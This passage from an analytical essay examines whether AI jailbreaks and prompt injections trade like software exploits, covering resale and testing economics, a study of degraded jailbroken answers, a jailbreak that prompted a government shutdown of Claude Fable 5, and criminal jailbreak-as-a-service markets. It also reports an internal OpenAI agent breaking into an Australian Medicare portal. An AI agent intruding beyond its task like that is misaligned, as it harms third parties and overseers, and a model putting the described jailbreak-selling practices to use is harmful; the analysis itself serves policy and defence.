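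States that can't get vetted access remain possible buyers. Russia is the clearest case, since OpenAI is helping Ukraine defend against Russian attacks and is very unlikely to approve a Russian agency. Russia also has a broker, Operation Zero, that already knows how to buy from foreigners. But Russian agencies can download GLM-5.3 like everyone else, so they too would be paying only for the lead. US sanctions on Operation Zero also make such a sale legally risky for the finder. China probably needs American models less, because it has its own strong developers.

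Vetted access would remove many of the buyers a finder could legally sell to, though some government demand would remain. A seller with only one or two possible customers has little bargaining power.

### Nobody can test a jailbreak in private

A buyer can test a phone exploit on a spare phone without the phone's maker learning anything from it. Hacking Team and Operation Zero both relied on this when they checked the code before paying. Most jailbreaks worth buying are for hosted models, which run only on the developer's servers. To test one, the buyer has to send it to the developer, who may log it. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and user bans depend on controlling access to the model, as the developer of a hosted model does.

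Models don't respond the same way every time, so a single success isn't a convincing test. A buyer needs about ten tries to tell whether a jailbreak works on nine requests out of ten or only on half of them. Suppose the seller uses five more to demonstrate it, and each try has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of leading the developer to notice and fix the problem. The chance that the jailbreak survives all 15 tries is 0.95^15, or 46%, so in more than half of such deals it would stop working before the first payment.

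Resale makes this worse. A broker earns more by selling the same item several times, and every new customer will want to test it. After five tries by the seller and ten by each of three customers, the item's chance of survival is 17%.

Instalments would also be harder to agree on. In the exploit trade they work because patches are public. When Adobe fixed one of Vitaliy Toropov's Flash exploits, he and Hacking Team could both see that it no longer worked. But the developer of a hosted model can change a classifier without telling anyone. If a jailbreak stops working in the second month, the cause may be a fix, a restriction on the buyer's account or a run of bad luck, and a dishonest buyer could falsely claim that it had stopped. Exclusive rights would be equally hard to enforce. A buyer whose jailbreak stops working early can't tell whether the seller sold it to someone else, another finder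 reported it, or the buyer's own tests revealed it to the developer. A jailbreak buyer therefore has less reason than an exploit buyer to pay extra for an exclusive sale.

How much this matters depends on the chance of detection per try, and 5% may be much too high. A good jailbreak gets past the classifier by definition, so a successful test may set off no alarm, and the developer would have to find it later among an enormous number of ordinary requests. If the chance is 0.1%, the jailbreak survives the same 35 tries 97% of the time, and a broker could do business. Only the developers can estimate the real figure, and a cautious buyer would have to assume it could be high.

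Sellers may also be able to avoid the problem by keeping the jailbreak and selling access to the answers. Customers would then see whether the service works without needing to hold the jailbreak themselves. That would still be a trade in jailbreaks, but it would look more like a subscription business than like Operation Zero.

Open-weight models are the exception, because a buyer can test a jailbreak for them on a private computer. But buyers have little reason to pay for such a jailbreak, since anyone with the model's files can often remove its refusals by retraining it.

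### Jailbroken answers can be worse than normal ones

An exploit that takes over a phone gives the attacker the phone's full abilities, but a jailbreak that gets an answer out of a model may also make that answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tried to measure how often this happens.

The damage a jailbreak does to a model's answers is hard to measure directly, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition maths. They got three of Meta's Llama models to refuse these subjects, either by instructing them to or by training them on examples of refusals. For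 Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's own safeguards would block them. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about odd but harmless things such as unicorns, and kept only those the model could still solve.

They then tried eight known kinds of jailbreak. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost, counting only the questions that it answered:

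tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The tax reached 92% in the worst case. The middle-sized Llama model normally got 94% of the school maths problems right, and one jailbreak cut that score by 91%, to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the tax was up to 26%, even though some of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the model hadn't lost the ability when it learned to refuse. The tax wasn't reliably lower for jailbreaks that succeeded more often. It also wasn't lower for larger models or higher for harder problems.

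Even a moderate tax could eliminate most of a jailbreak's price. If the criminal group in the earlier example lost 26% of its $50,000 a month, it would make $37,000, only $7,000 more than with the free model. After access costs, the ceiling on the price would drop from $117,000 to $32,500. At a 40% tax, the group would earn no more than with the free model, so it should pay nothing for the jailbreak.

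However, the tax (the ability a model loses when jailbroken) varies by jailbreak, and buyers could learn to test for it. They would then pay little for most jailbreaks and more for the few that leave the model's abilities intact, whose scarcity could raise their price further. This testing also takes more tries on the developer's servers, so the tax and the testing problem reinforce each other.

The figures are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 and the questions had short answers, whereas an attacker today would want a model to work through a long task. Nikolić and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark of multi-step tasks, AgentHarm, on which jailbroken models lost little ability, though it tested only one jailbreak. The 26% figure is not a reliable estimate of a jailbreak's effect on GPT-6 Astra.

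### Findings that these differences don't cover

These arguments concern jailbreaks, mostly for hacking. AISI warns against generalizing its results to other abilities, so the lead in biology, for example, could be longer or shorter. The arguments also have little bearing on dangerous-capability findings. Someone who pays for early evidence of what a model can do is buying information, and a free model is no substitute for knowing what a competitor's unreleased model can do.

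The largest gap in this argument is prompt injection, which is much closer to an ordinary exploit than a jailbreak is. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent (a system that takes actions for someone) will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. The mail assistant in the first section had this weakness.

A free model can't replace an attack on the victim's agent, because the attacker wants the victim's data and not the model's abilities. GLM-5.3 can write an excellent phishing e-mail but doesn't have a copy of anybody's mailbox. Vetted access doesn't help, since no developer's programme for defenders includes a stranger's files. The jailbreak tax hardly applies either, because the agent only has to do something simple that it does every day, such as forwarding a message, and it can do that well enough even if the attack has made it worse at maths.

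Testing is easier too, though not always private. A buyer can set up an account with the same product, fill it with made-up messages and see whether the attack works. If the agent uses a hosted model, the text still passes through the developer's servers, but a request to forward an e-mail stands out much less than a request for help with a weapon. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the buyer may be able to run the whole test offline. CAISI, which calls such attacks "agent hijacking", found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against them than other Chinese open-weight models.

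The value of a prompt injection depends on how many people use the agent and what they let it do. An attack on an experimental assistant that can read a calendar is worth little. One that worked on a widely used agent with access to its owners' mail and files would give a broker's customers much of what they now buy phone exploits to get.

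## The case that companies and governments are the ones with most reason to withhold

Both arguments so far are about outsiders who find something and might sell it. In the exploit trade, though, the main customers are governments, which keep what they buy secret, and many software makers used to prefer that nobody discuss flaws in their products at all. On a third view, the trade's main lesson is that companies and governments have the most reason to withhold, because the people with the most important AI findings work for them, have no need to sell anything, and have employers whom openness can harm a great deal.

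### Makers and governments both kept quiet about software flaws

In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a security researcher who had given a conference talk about a flaw in its routers. Cisco had already released a fix, but it didn't want the talk to circulate. For years, legal threats made researchers wary. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a report from a group convened in 2015 by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, found that 60% of researchers surveyed cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not report a flaw to the product's maker. Makers have changed a great deal since then and now pay bounties for such reports.

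Governments, by contrast, withheld flaws so they could use them. The NSA reportedly used one Windows exploit, EternalBlue, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the exploit in April, and in May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix.

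### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

Since 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or use it. ("Equities" are the agencies' interests.) Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the steps. An agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies on the review board, which include the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work, and if they can't agree, the board votes.

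When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to act. The board reviews any flaw it keeps secret every year, and must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw.

The government published its criteria in a revised charter in 2017. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw and how much damage could follow. It weighs these against the flaw's usefulness for spying, policing and military operations. It also considers how relations with companies and allies would change if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty,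 doubts that the board can judge the danger reliably. She points out that even Microsoft struggles to work out which medical devices and banking systems contain its code.

The board doesn't review flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement, and the agency only has to report the exclusion to the board's chair. This effectively lets sellers keep exploits out of the review, and a broker who wants to sell the same exploit to other customers has a strong reason to insist on such an agreement.

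Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The only annual count it seems to have published is a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 on their first review and 10 that it had kept secret in earlier years. The page doesn't include how many it kept secret. Nobody knows how many of the 39 the makers fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

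These counts are hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. If 29 disclosures were 90% of the year's first reviews, the board reviewed about 32 flaws for the first time and kept 3. At that rate, it would have taken more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws, even if those ten were every flaw it had kept in that time. The board may have released its whole stockpile in 2023, or it may have reviewed many more flaws in earlier years or kept more than a tenth of them. The 90% may also include flaws that it disclosed after years of use.

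Congress has written only the duty to report to it into law, so a president can change the rest.

### AI findings have no equivalent process

The Equities Process covers weaknesses in information systems. A prompt injection that gives an attacker access to someone else's email would probably qualify. A jailbreak fits less well, and evidence that a model is good at hacking isn't a flaw in any system. No published rule appears to stop an agency from finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra and keeping it secret without asking anyone else.

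The closest thing to a counterpart is in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026. President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies and with the voluntary help of AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm they are real and help distribute patches, starting with the most urgent. That could be very useful now that AI finds so many flaws. But the order doesn't mention jailbreaks, doesn't require companies to submit anything, and has no rule for a flaw that the NSA would rather use than fix.

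Dangerous capabilities come under a separate part of the order. Agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these up to 30 days before their other partners. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A government finding that a model is dangerous therefore starts out secret, with no board, deadline or yearly review to make it public. The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking ability, but it also has a lot to gain from a model that is good at breaking into computers.

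### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to restrict two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a jailbreak. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers meant to block hacking requests.

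Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards, essentially by getting it to treat a task it would have refused as routine defensive work. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is still unclear why Amazon tested the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked for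 Amazon's feedback.

At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off worldwide.

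Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Users had already complained that the first version was too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

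### The accounts disagree about how serious it was

Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It later found in tests that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

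If those tests are right, the jailbreak was worth nothing to a criminal. But reporting it took a model away from hundreds of millions of users.

The administration says Anthropic wouldn't act. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. Officials describe hours of talks early that Friday, while Anthropic's source describes a sudden deadline with no explanation of the threat.

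Officials had other worries too. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because so many organisations had access to Mythos. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but couldn't establish what evidence supported it. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, though Sacks denied any connection.

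Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report, thought the order was a mistake. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had made the kind of request defenders make every day, and that Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and she had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools, but as far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

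The outcome supports part of what each side claimed. Anthropic blocked the technique within weeks, as the administration had wanted, and the extra false alarms are the sort of drawback Moussouris predicted. The case for taking the model away from everyone looks weaker, because according to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI judged even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

### What others can learn from the episode

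A finder can learn that a jailbreak may be worth far more as news than as a tool, which suggests a kind of buyer who doesn't want to use it at all. In 2016 the security company MedSec took flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then made the problem public. Anthropic had already filed to list its shares when the government acted. A finder who would rather help the developer has a different problem, because the report may reach other people. Amazon's report went from its researchers to a chief executive and a cabinet secretary within days of the model's release.

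A company could save a jailbreak until a competitor launches a model, then report it to the government instead of the developer. Nothing suggests Amazon did this. It told Anthropic first, and it had at least $13 billion invested in the company. Fear of retaliation might normally discourage this tactic, since every model probably has jailbreaks. But an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos, so Anthropic couldn't have provoked a similar order against a competitor.

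For a developer, the question is whether to pass on a report that it could bury. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns $20 million a day from a model and that telling the government about a jailbreak carries a 5% chance of an 18-day shutdown. The expected loss is

0.05 × 18 × $20 million = $18 million

If the developer stays silent, the government may hear about the jailbreak anyway and react more harshly because it wasn't told. Say the chance of the same shutdown is 50% if the government finds out. Silence has the lower expected loss only if the chance of the government finding out is below 10%. That chance is far higher when the finder is Amazon, but it may be much lower when the finder is a lone researcher whose bounty terms require confidentiality. A developer that reasoned this way would withhold reports from the people with the least influence.

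Anthropic publicly promised more openness, at least towards the government. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks, give them early access to models and join the clearinghouse. It also opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began drafting a severity scale with other companies. The promises are voluntary, and Anthropic made them just after spending weeks persuading the government to lift an order. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could instead discourage developers from being open with the government. Other developers may also see less risk than the example suggests, because they don't have Anthropic's history with this administration.

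Developers also have a reason not to publish findings about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had warned repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and officials judged Amazon's modest jailbreak partly by what they thought it might unlock. A developer that had published less about its model's hacking ability might have faced a milder response.

### Evidence that could help a competitor

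An exploit loses its value when the software's maker learns of it, and evidence about how a developer builds its models similarly loses value when a competitor learns of it. The developer may therefore be willing for the public to know about a danger but still refuse to publish the evidence.

This is roughly what happened when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was in them. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for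 METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much detail a company can leave out of a public version. In that version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public wording was consistent with all of this, but nobody could have told from it how close the estimate was to 2.

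METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders would most like to see the evidence for this kind of judgement.

It's hard to say whether Anthropic has become more secretive. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The redactions in November were much more extensive, but METR had seen far more internal data by then, so there was more to redact. Outsiders also can't separate the company's motives, because keeping research methods from competitors could slow a dangerous race and also protects Anthropic's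 business.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June 2026, US time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days later (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

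OpenAI was withholding for only part of that time. It found the break-in during a review of billions of earlier agent runs and had documented it internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It apparently hadn't noticed for the first 55 days, which is a separate worry. For the remaining 29 days, it knew and didn't tell Services Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and then send a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

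During those 29 days, OpenAI knew of an unfixed flaw in a government website that anyone else could have found and used. The Equities Process would give the NSA less than three weeks to disclose a comparable flaw if no other agency objected. OpenAI wasn't trying to sell or use the flaw. Wanting a complete account was enough to delay disclosure, though embarrassment may have played a part.

The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message until nearly 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after the email. Messages the government later released show that its staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

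### Some secrecy protects the public

There are good reasons to withhold some findings. If a finder publishes a jailbreak before the developer can fix it, every attacker gets it for free. Publishing evidence about faster ways to do AI research could leave the industry with less time for safety work. An intelligence agency that keeps a software flaw secret may be able to use it to stop an attack.

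The first of these is a reason not to publish, but it doesn't justify keeping the problem from the people who can fix it. OpenAI could have written to Services Australia in August without telling anybody else. Evidence about AI research is harder to handle because no single organisation can fix the danger. Governments, other developers and the public would all need to prepare. Letting METR read the evidence in private is a reasonable compromise, since it lets independent experts check whether the company's conclusions follow. But METR needs the company's permission to see the evidence and to publish it.

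Developers do publish findings that reflect badly on them. In February Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work, and gave an unredacted version to METR (2026), which published its own criticisms. OpenAI posted an account of the Australian breach, although only after telling the government. These cases count against the strongest form of the third view, that institutions hide whatever they can. Candour can lead people to trust a company, and a warning that a model is too good at hacking also advertises its abilities. Developers are therefore probably more open about how powerful their models are than about failures of their own monitoring.

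### What the law makes developers report

The June executive order is voluntary for developers and explicitly creates no licensing requirement for new models. Binding duties come mainly from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model or from someone stealing or altering its files. They also include harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

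The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
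| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's files | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These triggers don't cover most dangerous AI findings. Amazon's jailbreak hurt nobody, so SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to report it. The same is true of the Medicare breach. The EU's five-day deadline comes closer to covering the breach, but it would apply only if the breach was serious enough, and OpenAI would then have had to report it to the EU, not to the Australian government. Australia now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

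The laws require more disclosure about dangerous capabilities. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries for models they use internally, normally every three months. But they may redact trade secrets from what they publish, and their incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

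These duties also apply only to developers. Neither law requires a finder who sells or keeps a jailbreak, or a government agency that buys one, to report it.

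## Who pays for jailbreaks today

Nobody has to report buying or selling a jailbreak, so most of the evidence about the trade comes from researchers who read criminal forums and sometimes buy what they find there. They have found many sellers and at least some paying customers, but prices are low. A set of jailbreak instructions costs about $30, and a month's access to a chatbot that supposedly answers anything usually costs less than $200. None of these researchers describes someone who found a jailbreak selling it exclusively to one buyer for anything near the price of a phone exploit.

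Most of the researchers who study this market work for security companies, which benefit when customers worry about AI-assisted crime. These researchers mainly count advertisements, and many of the advertisers are probably frauds. University researchers have been more careful, but their best studies cover 2023 and models that developers have long since replaced.

### The first jailbreaks were free

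Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on Reddit, Discord groups, websites that collect prompts and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Among the jailbreaks, the researchers identified 131 groups of similar prompts, which they call "communities".

Sharing jailbreaks seems to have been mostly a hobby. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts continued for more than 100 days and worked on an average of nine jailbreaks each. People that persistent could have become sellers, but they posted their work where others could copy it.

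Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three quarters came from the prompt-collection websites, so jailbreaks were becoming easier to find. But the study covered only places the researchers could find and join, and could not have detected a simultaneous move into private channels.

Five of the free jailbreaks worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. A criminal in 2023 therefore had little reason to pay for a secret one.

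Jailbreaks hadn't become much more elaborate by 2025. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than 2 million chatbot conversations, some from jailbreaking communities, and found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. This suggests most people who try to jailbreak a model aren't producing anything they could sell for much. But a few very sophisticated jailbreaks would hardly affect the averages in a sample that large.

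The free supply has since shrunk for at least some models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum users who asked for Claude jailbreaks and were told that the easy public ones were gone. New ones were said to be expensive to develop, because Anthropic eventually closes the accounts used for the work. Such scarcity could create a market, but some people still give jailbreaks away. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes a Russian-speaking forum user who claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5 within a day of its release in June 2026, and who posted the complete file with instructions. The claim may be false, but the user evidently valued the attention more than a sale.

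### What the first paid services sold

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of paid services so far. The researchers searched 13,353 listings, posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, for AI services that would write malware, phishing e-mails or scam websites. They found only 25 such listings, about one in 530, which advertised 14 services from 11 sellers. They also found 198 free projects of the same kind on two ordinary websites for sharing chatbots, for a total of 212 services and projects.

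The study is often cited for uncovering 182 jailbreaks, of which 179 came from the free projects and only three from the paid services. Three of the 14 paid services relied on jailbreaks, and five used models that refuse little or nothing. One used an ordinary model with its safeguards in place, and the researchers couldn't determine what the other five used. The customers were buying a chatbot that would help with crime, and in most cases there is no sign that it depended on a jailbreak.

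Prices ranged from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month, and sellers undercut one another. Services that relied on jailbreaks were often cheaper than those using specially adapted models. Lin and colleagues note that even the most expensive service cost half as much as a ready-made computer worm, at $399. This comparison slightly overstates how cheap the AI services were, because the worm was a finished product and two months of the $199 subscription would have cost about the same.

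Buying one was also risky. The researchers paid for ten services and received seven. The sellers of the other three, including WormGPT, the best-known service, took the money and sent nothing.

The study's most quoted figure is the $28,325 that WormGPT received. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to its two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Some of that money may have come from customers who got nothing for it. WormGPT also ran on a free open-source model, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, so the payments don't show that anyone was buying a jailbreak. Even if every payment was for a working product, the total is well below the $45,000 that Hacking Team paid for a single Flash exploit.

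### Counts of advertisements are unreliable

Several companies have counted jailbreak advertisements since then, but their results are hard to compare. The security company Kaspersky found 249 offers of jailbreak prompts in 2023, according to Claremont Graduate University's *The AI Data Broker Economy* (2025). That is ten times the number of listings in Lin and colleagues' study, but Lin and colleagues counted finished services rather than prompts.

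Another security company, Group-IB, has published two conflicting accounts of jailbreak posts on dark-web forums. One of its web pages reports 251 requests and offers by the end of the third quarter of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. The page cites Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026), but that white paper reports that the number of posts by the same date had only "almost equaled" the total for 2024.

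The white paper is probably right. Its quarterly figures total 214 posts for 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025, so there can't have been 251 in 2025 alone. The white paper does give the number 251, apparently as the count of posts about OpenAI's models since January 2021, possibly including duplicates. If the white paper is correct, posts increased by perhaps a third in 2025, from roughly a hundred a year. Some of these posts simply share a jailbreak, so the number of offers for sale is lower still.

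Other counts vary too much to show a trend. The security company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI tools on criminal forums and markets in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). Criminals' interest is unlikely to have grown 39-fold in two months. A few sellers reposting the same advertisement, or a change in where Halcyon looks, can produce a jump like that.

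Even a perfect count would measure what sellers hope to sell rather than their actual sales. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a volatile market full of hype, in which many services are short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names. Dozens of sellers have used the name WormGPT since the original closed in 2023. One of them claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, but Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of that claim in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*.

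### Most sellers resell somebody else's model

The advertisements show fairly reliably what kind of product is on offer, because researchers can buy it and take it apart. In 2025 Cato Networks, a security company, examined two chatbots for sale on the criminal site BreachForums. The Record reported that one was xAI's Grok and the other was Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, each with hidden instructions to ignore its rules. Such chatbots typically cost €60 to €100 a month, and some sellers offered a private installation for €5,000.

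Ciancaglini and Sancho, who work for the security company Trend Micro, reached the same conclusion about the market as a whole at the end of 2025. A handful of lasting sellers had replaced the earlier crowd of short-lived ones, and most offered what they call "jailbreak-as-a-service", in which customers pay for answers but don't receive the jailbreak itself. One service charged $300 a month for a model that it supposedly ran on its own computers, but the researchers found strong signs that it was secretly passing requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google.

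This arrangement avoids the problem of testing a jailbreak in secret, and if the jailbreak stops working, the seller can replace it without telling anyone.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined one such business in August 2026. The service advertised its own unrestricted model, but its website's code showed that it mainly rented Grok from xAI and added a jailbreak to every request. Subscriptions cost between $12.99 and $99 a month, and customers could also pay ten cents a message. The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both numbers are true, users had sent an average of about eight messages each, and all the messages together would have brought in $1,840 at ten cents each. Most users were probably trying the free version.

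Someone who calls himself Trim shows how a jailbreak can help a seller without being for sale. In March 2026 he joined a Russian-language crime forum and posted six ways of getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. He explained that he was new and wanted to earn the forum's trust. In June he came back with a product, an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites that used a jailbroken Claude for part of its work, according to Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. (Maor dates the first post to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, has 31 March.)

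Maor, who works for Cato, presents this as a quick move from tutorial to commercial platform. It's less clear that anybody paid, because Trim gave the first fifty testers free access and was still looking for partners to help him make money from the tool. He treated the six working methods he published as advertising, whereas in the exploit trade publishing them would have left the finder unable to sell them.

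Some people do sell jailbreaks directly. Group-IB found step-by-step instructions for about $30 and collections of reusable templates for several models. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the research company Open Measures found that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. In June 2026, ZeroFox saw a Telegram offer, with no prices listed, for jailbreaks of nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8. It found no Telegram offers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which had come out only days earlier.

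### Accounts can cost more than jailbreaks

A jailbreak for a hosted model is useless without an account, and developers close accounts they catch breaking the rules. A second trade supplies replacement accounts and keys. Trim, for example, told his readers where to buy a key to Claude for $4.

The best-documented case of the two trades working together is a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' login details exposed on public sites, used them to get into AI services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered the services to remove restrictions. They then sold access along with instructions for making forbidden content, much of it sexual images of celebrities.

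Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which "creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them to users, often in several price tiers, and the users made the images. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and got a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January, some members blamed one another in e-mails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 the company named four men, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

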